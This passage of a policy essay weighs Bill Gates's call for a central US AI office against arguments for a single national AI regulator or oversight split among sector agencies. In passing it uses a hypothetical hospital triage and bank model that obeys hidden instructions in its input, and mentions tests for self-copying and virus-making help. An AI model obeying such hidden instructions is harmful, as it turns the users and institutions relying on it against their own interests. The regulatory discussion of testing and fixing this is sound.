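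However, AI's effect on many fields does not by itself justify a central body. The weather affects farming, aviation and insurance, but that does not mean one office should make policy for all three. Gates's argument also depends on decisions in one field affecting another. He does say that the fields overlap in ways the present bureaucracy cannot handle, and his proposed tax on AI, discussed below, is an example.

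Think tanks with different politics support the claim about older institutions. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says that a small team of analysts could have foreseen many AI trends, such as the growth in energy demand, but that the government had neither the staff nor the mandate. A Brookings article on the White House's national AI policy framework observes that technologies from railways to atomic power required institutions with authority and expertise. It calls for an expert federal agency that sets obligations for companies, which is more than Gates asks for in step three.

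Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, thought Gates had "the diagnosis right, but the prescription wrong, at least in some places" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*). He thinks the United States does not need new agencies if the existing ones adopt the right policies.

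An agency's original purpose is a poor guide to what it can do now. The FTC, which Congress created in 1914, made Rite Aid delete its facial recognition algorithms. The Action Plan gave the Labor Department one of the tasks on Gates's list, directing it to set up a research hub to study AI's effects on workers. *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, published when the hub had not yet launched, proposes ways for it to collect data and analyse them frequently.

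Etzioni's advice works only where an agency already has the necessary power, and no agency has a general power to keep dangerous models off the market. But Congress could give that power to an existing agency, as several pending bills would. The America First Policy Institute likewise wants Congress to give CAISI more money, a basis in law and "interagency levers". Gates's second claim is therefore a better argument for new powers than for a new institution. His August process, which starts by identifying where existing institutions fail, could easily lead Congress to fix some of them.

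### What agencies miss when they act alone

Gates argues that a labour ministry may understand changes in the job market but not the safety risks of AI, and that a business regulator may understand market concentration but not AI's effects on teenagers. Serious Insights agrees, adding that utilities see data centres, education departments see learning, and each can miss how its decisions affect other areas. Senators Cantwell and Rounds also pressed for a "comprehensive approach" in their October letter to Clayton and Kratsios, according to the Senate Commerce Committee, although both recipients already had coordinating jobs.

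Gates treats two separate problems as one here. One is that agencies lack information about each other's fields. They can reduce that problem fairly easily by sharing reports, lending each other staff or meeting regularly, none of which requires a body with power over them.

The other, harder problem is that no agency has the authority to trade one goal against another. For example, Gates proposes a tax on AI tokens, the small units of text and other data by which companies measure and bill AI use. He wants the tax to slow the replacement of workers and pay for retraining, with exceptions for uses that make medicine and education cheaper. Etzioni asked whether taxing American tokens would push customers towards Chinese models. The Treasury can estimate the revenue, the Labor Department the jobs saved and the Commerce Department the sales lost, but none of them has the authority to decide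 how many lost sales to accept for each job saved.

Congress and the president do have that authority, though. Congress writes the tax code, and the president can settle disputes between departments. Voters can remove both, but they could not vote out the appointed head of a new office. It is not obvious that such a person should decide how much economic growth the country gives up to protect jobs.

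In Gates's defence, Congress and the president have time for only a few of these conflicts. Agencies settle the rest by acting first or leaving the matter alone. A central office could resolve the smaller disputes and prepare the larger ones for elected politicians. That would be useful, but much more modest than ranking priorities across thirteen fields. Gates also said in Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* that neither US party was "very knowledgeable or being thoughtful" about AI. If he is right, the office's leaders, appointed by one of those parties, may not start out much wiser about AI than the officials they direct.

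There is also a reasonable argument for keeping agencies separate, since an agency with one mission may defend a goal that a central office would give up. Gates's word "fiefdoms" implies that the boundaries between agencies only protect officials' authority.

### Whether a central body could do better

The least developed part of Gates's case is the inference that a central body would succeed because agencies acting alone fail. Statutes set many of the federal agencies' duties. If the law requires the FDA to establish that a device is reasonably safe, a White House office cannot tell it to skip that requirement to speed up AI adoption. The office could influence matters that the statutes leave open, such as which investigations come first or how soon an agency writes a new rule. To do more, it would need Congress to change the statutes.

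It would also depend on the Labor Department for job figures and on the NSA for assessments of cyberattacks, and each agency would have reasons to present its own work favourably. A large staff of experts could check what the agencies reported, but would repeat much of the agencies' work.

Serious Insights accepts that more coordination is justified but warns against "a single monumental institution built around one forecast", which might be obsolete before it opened. It recommends modular institutions that could adapt to different kinds of AI and would watch for signs that their forecasts were wrong. This objection applies more to the grand framework in Gates's essay than to the office in his letter, because a government can reorganise a small coordinating office in weeks. That flexibility also makes it easy for a president to reorganise an office that gives unwelcome advice.

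Serious Insights also warns that the governments and companies that control AI infrastructure could capture a global AI institution. At national level, the more immediate danger may be the president's power. A second Brookings article, which argues for a new federal law on AI governance, raises concerns about the administration's use of export controls against Anthropic's models, which it calls a "kill switch". The article argues that if the executive can bypass statutes with enforcement letters, it will ignore any new federal framework when that suits its short-term aims. It calls on Congress to change how export controls work as part of the new law.

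The warning applies to step three because a president who wanted to punish an AI company could do so more easily through one office that directs every agency than by persuading a dozen agencies separately. Congress could list the matters on which the office may give directions, require it to publish those directions, and forbid it to intervene in cases against particular companies. But these limits would reduce the flexibility that makes a central office attractive. Other countries and earlier US administrations have run coordinating offices with varying powers, and their experience is better evidence of how well such an office would work than anything in Gates's two texts.

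### Starting before a crisis

Gates wants governments to build institutions "before the disruption forces governments into crisis mode". He concedes in the letter that AI has so far had only a small effect on the overall labour market, but says it will be too late to act once the effect is much larger. Slow hiring at the Pentagon's AI office supports his view that building capacity takes time.

The urgency of the work depends on the danger. *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* notes that some economists expect modest near-term effects on jobs, while other economists and several leading developers see a possibility of large ones within one to five years. A government that designs a permanent institution now might design it for the wrong problem. Collecting better employment data is cheap and useful under either forecast, so it can begin at once. The case for acting early is stronger for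 biological and cyber attacks, where waiting for conclusive evidence may mean waiting for a successful attack. These risks fall mainly under Gates's fifth and seventh steps, and a central office would only help other agencies deal with them.

Etzioni found a tension in the essay. Gates wrote that "we do not have the luxury of moving slowly", but, as Etzioni read him, he wanted to slow AI down until new policies and global agencies were in place. Gates also told Axios that apart from robots "the bad stuff is imminent", and an institution that takes years to build will not be ready in time to deal with imminent dangers.

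The December letter partly answers this. A coordinating office can open much sooner than a new regulator, and existing agencies could use the enforcement powers in step five while the office hires staff. Etzioni also wants quick action, because he thinks it is not too late now but may be in three years. He and Gates therefore disagree mainly about who should do the work.

Gates seems unsure that governments will act before a crisis. At an Axios event just before he published the letter, he predicted significant cyberattacks every week in the coming years and said he hoped such incidents would get the United States to "wake up".

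### The comparison with 9/11

Gates compares the task to the US government's reorganisation after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which he describes as its largest since the Second World War. That reorganisation was meant to improve one function, national security. Gates argues that AI "will require much, much more" because it affects that function and many others.

This argument from scale assumes that the earlier reorganisation was roughly the right size for its purpose, but the comparison shows only what the government did. If a smaller reform would have served national security as well, we can learn little from the example about how much reform AI requires. Anyone relying on the comparison needs to examine how the resulting Department of Homeland Security has performed, which Gates does not do in the passage.

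After the 9/11 attacks, President Bush first set up a coordinating office in the White House. In November 2002, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, which merged 22 agencies or parts of agencies. Two years later, Congress created a director of national intelligence to coordinate the intelligence agencies without merging them. Gates's step three resembles the White House office and the intelligence director much more than the department. Clayton, who now leads Trump's AI group, holds the post of intelligence director.

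The number of functions may count against Gates's proposal. The agencies that moved into the new department had many other duties, such as rescuing sailors and collecting customs revenue, but the reform had one main aim, to prevent another attack. AI policy has no single main aim. Gates wants to protect jobs, speed up medical research, keep children safe, improve public services and defend against biological weapons, and these goals sometimes conflict. If reorganising the government around one purpose was an enormous undertaking, giving one body a dozen purposes could be unmanageable. A cautious reader might therefore see the comparison as a reason to prefer a smaller body with fewer tasks.

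The timing of the earlier reform is also awkward for Gates, because the government reorganised after a catastrophe and he wants Congress to act before one. He could fairly reply that this is his point, and that legislators who act in advance have more time to decide which agencies to combine and which to leave alone. But the example also suggests why Congress may not act in advance, since it found a common purpose after the attacks that it has not yet found in response to a forecast of harm.

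### Gates's critics and his interests

Gates has described himself as a possibly flawed messenger because of his wealth and his history at Microsoft. In 2000 a federal court found that the company had repeatedly abused its monopoly while he ran it. Emails from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that were disclosed this year drew new attention to Gates's contacts with him, and Gates testified about those contacts before a House committee in June. Gates argues that he is still well placed to speak about AI because he is an industry insider who no longer has to make a profit for a company. None of this affects whether his premises are true, but it may affect how many members of Congress are willing to support him publicly.

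His financial interests are more relevant, because he has philanthropic and commercial reasons to want AI to succeed, even if he does not keep the profits himself. Gates left Microsoft's board in 2020 but still has investments in technology, and he says the profits go solely to his foundation, according to Gizmodo. The foundation plans to promote beneficial uses of AI, including in Africa, and Breakthrough Energy, a company he founded, will use AI to help develop cheap clean energy.

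Fried reports that Gates also endorsed recent proposals for AI restrictions and safety standards from leaders of companies that new rules would cover: Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Amodei had told ABC News in June that he wanted the government to be able to block unsafe technology "in a narrow way". Support from the leading developers makes a law easier to pass, but it should also make legislators look closely at which competitors the law would burden.

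That scrutiny applies especially to the part of step five that would prohibit releasing sufficiently powerful models in forms that let users remove their safeguards. This would mostly affect developers that publish their models for anyone to download and modify. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models on their own servers, and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. The restriction may still be justified, since a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Other parts of Gates's programme would hurt the same companies. A tax on tokens would raise the price of the AI services that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and Microsoft is racing to get its corporate customers to use more of these services.

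## The case for one national AI regulator

Gates does not call for a single regulator, but others have proposed a dedicated agency for AI or robotics for more than a decade. Few of them wanted one body with power over AI in every sector. Some wanted an advisory body, and others wanted an office to license the largest developers. The arguments for concentrating authority support some of these designs more strongly than others.

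### From a robotics commission to a Department of AI

In 2014 Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, published *The case for a federal robotics commission* with Brookings. His opening example was Toyota, whose customers had reported that their cars accelerated on their own. NHTSA found that floor mats could trap the pedals, but it lacked the expertise to rule out a software fault. It asked NASA for help, and NASA's engineers cleared Toyota's electronics in 2011. Calo thought the government could not keep relying on NASA's engineers to examine cars. He wanted a small commission of engineers, lawyers and policy experts to fund research, advise other agencies and file briefs in court cases.

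The commission would not have made rules, at least at first. Calo thought a full enforcement body would be "deeply inadvisable" so early, but he described the commission as the starting point for an agency that could eventually regulate. Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* expressed doubt that it would remain advisory, and Calo's description partly supports that doubt.

Andrew Tutt asked for much more in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He argued that criminal law and injury lawsuits could not cope with complex algorithms. He proposed a specialist agency that would sort algorithms into classes, and companies would need its approval to sell those in certain classes. Tutt thought this required uniform federal rules, expert judgement and political independence.

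The idea reached a wider audience in May 2023, when Altman asked senators for a licensing agency, tests for dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself, and audits by outside experts. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed a similar plan within days, and the company's blueprint would have licensed data centres as well as large models. But supporting a regulator in principle evidently did not commit a company to accepting its rules. Nine days after his testimony, Altman warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's planned AI law, according to Brookings.

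Several senators proposed their own versions that year. Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham wanted a commission that would require licences only from "dominant" platforms, identified by their sales and number of users. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) note that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a test of market power can miss an important company.

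The Trump administration rejected this approach, then briefly seemed to reconsider. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration might hold back advanced models until they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff soon softened the remark, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), a critique of the idea. In July the outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing, PYMNTS reported in *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

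Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, took the opposite approach in September with a bill to create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill would pause the most advanced AI development until the department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence. It had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

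### A plan for a US Agency for AI

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Verma, Salha and three other leadership fellows at Dartmouth College set out a more detailed design for a US Agency for Artificial Intelligence. The agency would come close to a single regulator, since it would cover everything from note-taking apps to autonomous weapons. It would certify AI for deployment but would not regulate research and development. The duties would depend on how a system is used, how serious its mistakes could be, whether a person could realistically catch them, and whether it affects protected rights or involves the state's power to coerce.

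| Tier | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consumer chatbots, writing aids, customer service | Tell users that they are dealing with AI, explain its limits, keep records, accept complaints |
| 2 | Hiring, credit scoring, school grading, benefit eligibility | Also test for bias, document training data, pass a yearly independent audit, leave final decisions to people, allow appeals |
| 3 | Medical diagnosis, police facial recognition, autonomous weapons | Also follow safety and ethics protocols, pass review by an expert board, accept oversight of every user |

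The agency could suspend, recall or ban a system in any tier. It would also hold search engines responsible if they let people find and use uncertified AI.

A Secretary of AI would run the agency, which would have some of the Federal Reserve's insulation from politics, but presidents can dismiss department secretaries at will. The president would nominate the review board, and both houses of Congress would confirm its members for terms of two to four years, although the Constitution lets only the Senate confirm officers.

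The plan has no stated source of funding. It also leaves open which responsibilities would stay with existing agencies such as the FDA, which already authorises many of the medical systems in the third tier. The plan is inconsistent about whether the board reviews every AI system before certification or only those in the third tier. The board would have a few dozen staff, so whether the scheme could work depends on which is meant.

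The triage assistant would probably fall into the third tier, so the board would examine it before the hospital could switch it on. The bank's loan assistant would fall into the second. But a consumer chatbot built on the same model would fall into the first, with little more than disclosure duties. The model's tendency to obey hidden instructions might therefore escape serious examination until it appeared in a hospital product. A chatbot that could help someone make a virus would also start in the first tier, unless the agency considered what it could do as well as its normal use.

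### Pooling scarce experts

Testing a frontier model takes people who understand how developers train it and how users get round its safeguards. Some tests also need a virologist or a specialist in bank networks. Governments employ few such people, and the main US federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000 a year, far below what leading AI companies offer experienced researchers. If 24 specialists were split evenly among eight agencies, each agency would have three, too few to test a model and investigate complaints at the same time. In a single regulator, the 24 could work as one team, share expensive computing power and apply what they learned from testing AI in banks to its use in hospitals.

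The published staffing figures, now a few years old, show how thinly the government had spread its experts. Guha and colleagues cite a federal advisory committee's finding that the Justice Department's programme on civil rights and AI listed one attorney. The department had asked for 24 full-time staff, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau planned to hire 25 technologists. The Pentagon has more recently struggled to fill its AI posts, which suggests the shortage has lasted.

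Pooling these people would also take them away from agencies that need them. The FDA approved its first AI medical device in 1995 and had approved 950 by August 2024, and its reviewers learned a good deal from this work about how such devices behave in clinics. Guha and colleagues fear that a new agency that hired well could draw staff away from existing ones. They count at least eight agencies with AI-related powers and advise against an "AI superregulator", which would start without deep knowledge of employment, finance or medicine.

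Regulators can also rely on experts who work at other agencies. NASA's engineers answered the question about Toyota even though NASA has no power over carmakers, and CAISI could do similar work for every sector regulator. Congress already lets several financial regulators set their own pay, and it could give CAISI the same freedom.

Proponents can reply that borrowing experts works only when an agency knows that it needs them. Congress had directed the Transportation Department to look for electronic causes in Toyota's cars. Calo recalls that when the Federal Aviation Administration dealt with drones, it first described its expertise as safety and formally considered privacy only after heavy outside pressure. A regulator with its own engineers could open an investigation that no sector agency had thought to request. This is a good argument for letting a central team start its own inquiries,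 but the team could have that power without taking over medicine and banking.

### Repairing a model at its source

A regulator with power over an AI developer can issue one order to fix a model that many companies share, whereas sector regulators might have to issue hundreds. Without that order, vendors serving hospitals and banks would each build their own filter for hidden instructions, and the filters would probably miss different attacks.

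A single order to fix a model may still require many separate repairs. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, an update can reach every customer quickly. But vendors that downloaded and fine-tuned their own copies would have to install the new version and repeat their fine-tuning. An update can also change the model's behaviour unexpectedly. For example, a version that ignores hidden instructions might also ignore a nurse's note that a patient is getting worse. Someone with medical knowledge therefore has to test the triage assistant again after the update.

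In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin separates rules on the use of AI from control over its development, and doubts that controlling development can work. Dozens of countries pursue frontier research, the knowledge is public, and anyone with enough money can buy the computing power, so no country alone can limit what capabilities exist. This is a serious problem for a regulator that hopes to prevent dangerous models anywhere, but it matters less for faults in products that Americans buy, because a developer that wants American hospitals and banks as customers has a reason to obey American orders. A regulator confined to frontier models could give those orders too, so the argument supports central power over developers more than central power over everyone who uses AI.

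### Licensing before release

Most proposals for a powerful AI agency would have it approve models or products before release. The process would run roughly like this:

1. The law defines what needs a licence, for example by the computing power used in training, by capability or by intended use.
2. The agency and the developer agree on tests and on what counts as a pass.
3. The developer runs the tests and submits the results with a record of its methods. Agency staff or independent auditors check them.
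4. The agency grants the licence, refuses it or attaches conditions, such as limiting access to approved users.
5. After release the developer reports incidents and applies again if it changes the model substantially. The agency can withdraw the licence.

Some proposals also require a licence to develop a model, because someone could steal it, or its developer could use it internally, before anyone applied to release it.

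The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) examines why approval works for medicines but takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. The FDA's strength comes mainly from controlling entry to the market. A company that cannot market a drug to doctors cannot sell it, so it has a strong reason to do the research the FDA asks for. Once a drug is on sale, the FDA can still monitor it and use recalls, but it has much less influence.

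Approval also makes companies produce knowledge. They have to show that a drug is safe and effective, and they agree with FDA staff in advance on *end points*, the measurements that determine whether a trial has succeeded. Much of what the public knows about how medicines work comes from research that companies had to do. Doctors and insurers are a second check because they can decline to recommend or pay for a drug that the FDA has approved. AI developers mostly choose their own tests, which tend to look for dangers and seldom establish whether a product does any good.

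AI has no comparable point of control. The nearest thing the AI Now Institute found is FedRAMP, a certification that cloud services need before they can hold federal data. Congress could create a broader certification, but it would have to decide which companies belong to the AI market. If building AI for internal use counted, Walmart would be an AI company. The Dartmouth rule on search engines is an attempt to control access, though anyone who knows a website's address could get round it. Microsoft's idea of licensing data centres looks more promising for the largest models, because they need so much hardware, but it would not cover data centres in other countries or small models that run on ordinary computers.

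The institute thinks drug-style approval suits finished applications better than the models beneath them, because nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model in advance. Guha and colleagues make the same objection by comparing AI with cars, whose crash tests imitate common accidents. A model built for no particular task has no typical failures to reproduce in a test. Capability tests of the kind Altman proposed partly answer this objection, because an agency can check whether a model gives a novice working instructions for making a virus without knowing all the model's uses. But those tests cannot show that the model will rank emergency patients fairly.

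Frequent updates are another difficulty. Developers revise their models constantly, whereas a drug stays the same after approval. Requiring a new licence for every change would delay updates, including safety fixes. The FDA has begun to let makers of AI devices describe planned updates in their first application and carry them out without further approval, but this does not cover new settings or new groups of patients. People use general-purpose models in new settings all the time, so an AI agency could not simply copy the FDA's solution.

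Opponents worry most about delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* notes that the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol three years after Europe had it, and cites estimates that delays to such drugs cause thousands of deaths a year. It also contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a typical drug with AI models that often last 10 to 15 months. That comparison overstates the regulator's share of the time, because drug development includes the company's own research and trials. Guha and colleagues give 10.1 months as the FDA's median review time for standard drug applications in 2018.

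Ten months would still take up most of a model's commercial life. Congress could set a shorter deadline, but hurried reviewers may accept weaker evidence, and researchers suspect this is partly how the FDA became faster. Hasty releases can also kill people. In the 1930s, a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people before Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were safe.

Licensing can also shut out small firms. One study put the median cost of bringing a new medicine to market at $1.141 billion. Testing a model should cost far less, but a large developer can still afford it more easily than a small one. Exempting small models would help, but Guha and colleagues warn that small models keep catching up with large ones. The exemption could therefore let through the capabilities that the licence was meant to control. Without an exemption, the agency might receive more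 applications than it could handle.

The legal obstacles look more manageable. The First Amendment may protect some model algorithms and outputs, but Mark and Scher conclude in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) that this does not rule out regulation.

Guha and colleagues prefer to start with incident reports and independent audits, which need fewer government experts. Proponents of licensing can accept both and still argue that an incident report comes too late once thousands of people have downloaded a model. Their case is strongest where a mistake would be catastrophic and irreversible, and much weaker for scheduling tools and customer service.

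### Closing gaps

If Congress makes one agency responsible for AI, that agency can't pass a problem to another regulator. If CAISI reported a dangerous model, the agency would have to act, and Congress would know whom to question if it didn't.

An agency acting under a new statute would also be in a stronger position in court than one stretching an old consumer protection law to cover frontier models. In 2022 the Supreme Court required agencies to have clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. In 2024 it ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The AI Now Institute therefore advises Congress to give any new agency express power to interpret unclear parts of its statute.

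However, Congress could give an existing agency the same express powers by statute. A single regulator's authority would also depend on what counts as "AI". Suppose the hospital replaces its assistant with a simple points formula that ranks patients over 75 just as unfairly. Those patients would wait as long as before, but the AI regulator may have no power over a formula that a nurse could work out on paper. The health regulator would have to take the case, perhaps after its best technical staff had left for the new agency.

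### One definition and one place to report

AI is hard to define, and one expert agency could write a single definition and correct it for everyone at once. Nevada's first law on driverless cars, in 2011, covered any substitution of AI for a human operator, which would have imposed heavy obligations on ordinary cars with automatic braking. The state had to repeal that definition and write another. Guha and colleagues find that federal policymakers use definitions from two different statutes and a third from NIST.

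A single national regulator could also collect all AI incident reports. The FDA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the agencies for workplace safety, consumer products and cybersecurity each have their own reporting arrangements. A vendor with products in hospitals and factories could save time by reporting to one office.

However, merging federal agencies would leave in place the patchwork of state laws that Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, calls "costly, confusing, and self-defeating." A shared online form could give companies one place to report without a merger, if it sent each report to every agency concerned.

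A common definition of AI does not produce a common standard of fairness either. A lender may have to treat applicants of different ages alike, whereas a triage nurse may have good medical reasons to put an 80-year-old first. A single regulator would need separate rules for lending and triage, so it would reduce companies' paperwork more than the work of making their products comply.

### An agency with one mission

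An agency that regulates only AI has no other duties to put ahead of it, and its head has to explain to Congress why a faulty chatbot has not been fixed. The head of a banking regulator will deal with a failing bank before a faulty chatbot. Brookings argued in 2023 that AI should be at the centre of an agency's remit because agencies that add it to older duties would struggle to keep up with the technology.

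Having a single mission keeps an agency's leaders from neglecting AI, but Congress can still underfund the agency. CAISI, for example, gets only $10 million a year. The FTC, which oversees most of the consumer economy, had $430 million in 2023, and the FDA had $7.2 billion in 2024.

It can also make officials too cautious. They get the blame when a product they approved hurts someone, while few people notice the patients who would have benefited from a product they delayed. A health regulator at least hears from doctors who want better diagnostic tools. An AI regulator would hear more about accidents, unless its statute also required it to count the benefits of the products it delayed.

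A national AI regulator could protect its budget by charging developers for reviews, as the FDA charges the companies it regulates. By one 2022 estimate, company fees paid for 65 per cent of the FDA's work. The FDA negotiates those fees with the industry every five years and reports to the companies on whether it has met its deadlines. The AI Now Institute thinks this arrangement weakens the agency considerably. An AI regulator might depend on half a dozen large developers for most of its fees, which would make it harder to refuse any one of them.

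## The case for dividing AI oversight among agencies

Opponents of a national AI regulator mostly want existing agencies to oversee AI. They praise the expertise of sector regulators but disagree about how much those regulators should do. Some would give them strong new powers. Others want few new rules of any kind, and oppose an AI agency largely because it would write new ones.

### Strong sector rules or few rules

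Alex Engler's *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation*, published by Brookings, sets out a detailed plan for strong sector rules. Agencies such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Department of Health and Human Services could subpoena data, code and models from companies that make or use algorithms in their fields. They could also write binding rules for a whole category of algorithms, such as résumé screeners. An agency would first have to show that the category can threaten access to health care, economic opportunity or essential services, and that the agency already has authority over the process in which the algorithms are used. The category would also have to affect many people, or more than a quarter of a particular group, such as an occupation.

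Under this plan, the health department could demand the triage vendor's training records, compare the assistant with rival products and set an accuracy standard for all of them. That could fix the low ranking of patients over 75. It would help less with the hidden instructions, which the bank's supervisor would have to discover separately.

Some opponents of a central AI regulator want few AI rules. *Free to Prosper* (2025), from the libertarian Competitive Enterprise Institute, demands "No Department of AI" and opposes licences for models. Thierer (2025), in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, asked Congress to temporarily halt certain new federal, state and local AI rules while keeping existing laws in force. He pointed out that the American internet industry grew up without a "Federal Internet Bureau". In March 2026, the Trump White House's *National Policy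 Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly advised Congress not to "create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* endorsed that advice.

Some authors take a middle position. Nabil (2025), in *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused U.S. Approach to AI Governance*, written for the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, rejects the view that every AI rule is harmful. He wants Congress to write shared principles into law and have sector regulators apply them, with a duty to consider innovation as well as risk. Mittelsteadt (2024), in *Shaping the AI Revolution*, a brief for the market-oriented Mercatus Center, proposes spending more on enforcing existing laws.

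### Harm depends on use

Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, testified beside Sam Altman in May 2023 and opposed his proposal for a licensing agency. In *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*, published in The Hill, she called for making "every agency an AI agency". She argued that AI's risk to society arises "at the point where it touches people", and that a new AI agency would lack the Federal Railroad Administration's understanding of railways.

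Nabil adds that even a single workplace contains very different risks. An algorithm that runs a nuclear plant could cause a disaster, while one that looks for scratches on the plant's walls probably could not. Similarly, the Stimson Center would not put the largest dangers, such as a collapse of the job market and a new biological weapon, in one policy framework because they differ so much in scale and method.

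This argument is strong for the triage assistant's ranking of older patients, since only someone who knows emergency medicine can tell whether the ranking is wrong. It is much weaker for a model that can help an amateur make a virus, because the model has that ability before anyone chooses a use for it, and no sector regulator is clearly the right one to handle it. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, accordingly argue for regulating AI as a technology as well as in its particular applications.

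Mittelsteadt proposes regulating "conduct, not AI models". Fraud and murder have been crimes for centuries, whatever tools people used, so laws against them do not go out of date when technology changes. But a law against murder applies once somebody has tried to commit one, and a person who releases a virus may never face trial. Mittelsteadt also proposes measures to make society less vulnerable, and research into tools that trace harmful output to a particular model. These tools would help investigators after an attack, whereas a regulator with power over developers might prevent it.

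The administration's framework has the same weakness, according to Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development*, which finds nothing in it about evaluating the safety of frontier models. That slightly overstates the gap, because the framework asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies can understand what frontier models can do and plan for the dangers. But it gives those agencies no power to stop a release. A Brookings article on federal AI law proposes that a designated government body license frontier models after independent audits, and notes that Illinois already requires yearly audits of large models. Such licensing could still leave hospitals to the health regulator and banks to their supervisors.

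### Existing laws and the delay of a new agency

Many statutes apply to AI without mentioning it. Researchers from Georgetown University, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, cite the Federal Aviation Administration, which must set minimum safety standards for aircraft, engines and propellers whether or not an aircraft carries AI. Mittelsteadt cites a ruling by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that an older law on automated calls covers AI-generated voices, so the commission needed no new statute to tell the industry that such calls were off limits.

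Both examples concern agencies with clear authority over the product. Engler found that other agencies lack it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission cannot directly enforce discrimination law against a vendor that develops and sells a biased hiring tool, and companies that sell algorithmic credit scores fall outside the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, former FCC chairman Tom Wheeler argues more broadly that legislators wrote these laws for an industrial economy, and that several agencies acting separately in their own sectors do not amount to a national policy.

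Agencies may not know which of their powers apply to AI. A 2020 executive order required them to identify their authority over it, but Mittelsteadt reports that only 12 per cent complied. He blames the timing, because President Trump signed the order weeks before leaving office, and it made nobody responsible for carrying it out. Agencies also largely ignored an order to list their own uses of AI until Congress made the lists a legal requirement. Mittelsteadt proposes that the budget office or another agency publish a map of who regulates which use, so that Congress could see the gaps and contradictions. This seems worth doing before deciding whether to merge agencies, and it would cost very little.

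Montgomery warned that a new agency would take years to create and would complicate existing overlaps. The delay is a fair concern but not a decisive one, because Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 and it opened a year later, and existing agencies are not necessarily faster. Engler concedes that a rule under his plan could take several years to write, and that companies might challenge it in court or a new administration might abandon it halfway. His plan would also leave agencies short of technical staff.

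The concern about duplication is more serious. Banks use both software and people to decide on loans, and often a person signs off on what the software recommends. Engler argues that with a central AI regulator, the banking agencies would supervise the loan officer and the AI regulator would supervise the algorithm, even though the two produce a single decision. As companies automated more decisions, work would shift away from the agencies that understand lending. AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* also treats a new agency's relationship with existing ones as a question the new agency's designers must settle. A regulator confined to frontier models would mostly avoid the problem, because no older agency supervises the training of models.

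### Whether one regulator is easier to capture

*Regulatory capture* means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees rather than the public. It rarely requires bribery, since officials may depend on companies for information, hope to work for them later, or hear from them far more often than from anyone else. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* argues that regulators devoted to one industry run the highest risk of capture, partly because they and the companies they know share an interest in avoiding disruption. Companies that help design the first rules can also choose ones that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The article describes senators at the May 2023 hearing as "chummy" with Altman.

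R Street would leave AI with regulators such as the bank supervisors and the carmakers' regulator, but they are also at risk if regulators devoted to one industry are the easiest to capture. A regulator for all AI would hear from hospitals, lenders, unions and schools as well as developers, and those groups often want different things. A body that dealt only with the half-dozen companies that make frontier models would be the most exposed to capture. R Street's objection is therefore stronger against an office that licenses frontier models than against a regulator for all AI.

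Dividing power makes capture harder only if several agencies can act on the same product. Suppose an industry has a 30 per cent chance of capturing any one agency. If three agencies can each block a dangerous product, and capturing one doesn't affect the chance of capturing the others, the industry has a 2.7 per cent chance of capturing all three. But when oversight is divided by sector, usually only one agency has power over a given product, so the industry needs to capture only that agency, and its chance of doing so is still 30 per cent.

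The few-rules camp also has a problem with industry influence. The White House framework relies on existing regulators and "industry-led standards", and companies have no need to capture a regulator if they write the standards themselves. People who favour a new agency have not solved the problem of capture either. *New Digital Regulator Summit 2026* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026), a research agenda for a possible digital regulator, lists how to design an agency that resists capture among its open questions.

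### One mistaken rule for the whole economy

A single regulator can make the same mistake in every industry. Suppose it allows only AI whose individual decisions can be explained. That might be a good rule for loans, since applicants who know why they were rejected can correct a wrong figure. In hospitals, it could rule out a scanner that finds more tumours than any explainable alternative. If banking and health had separate regulators writing their own rules, the health regulator might not adopt this one.

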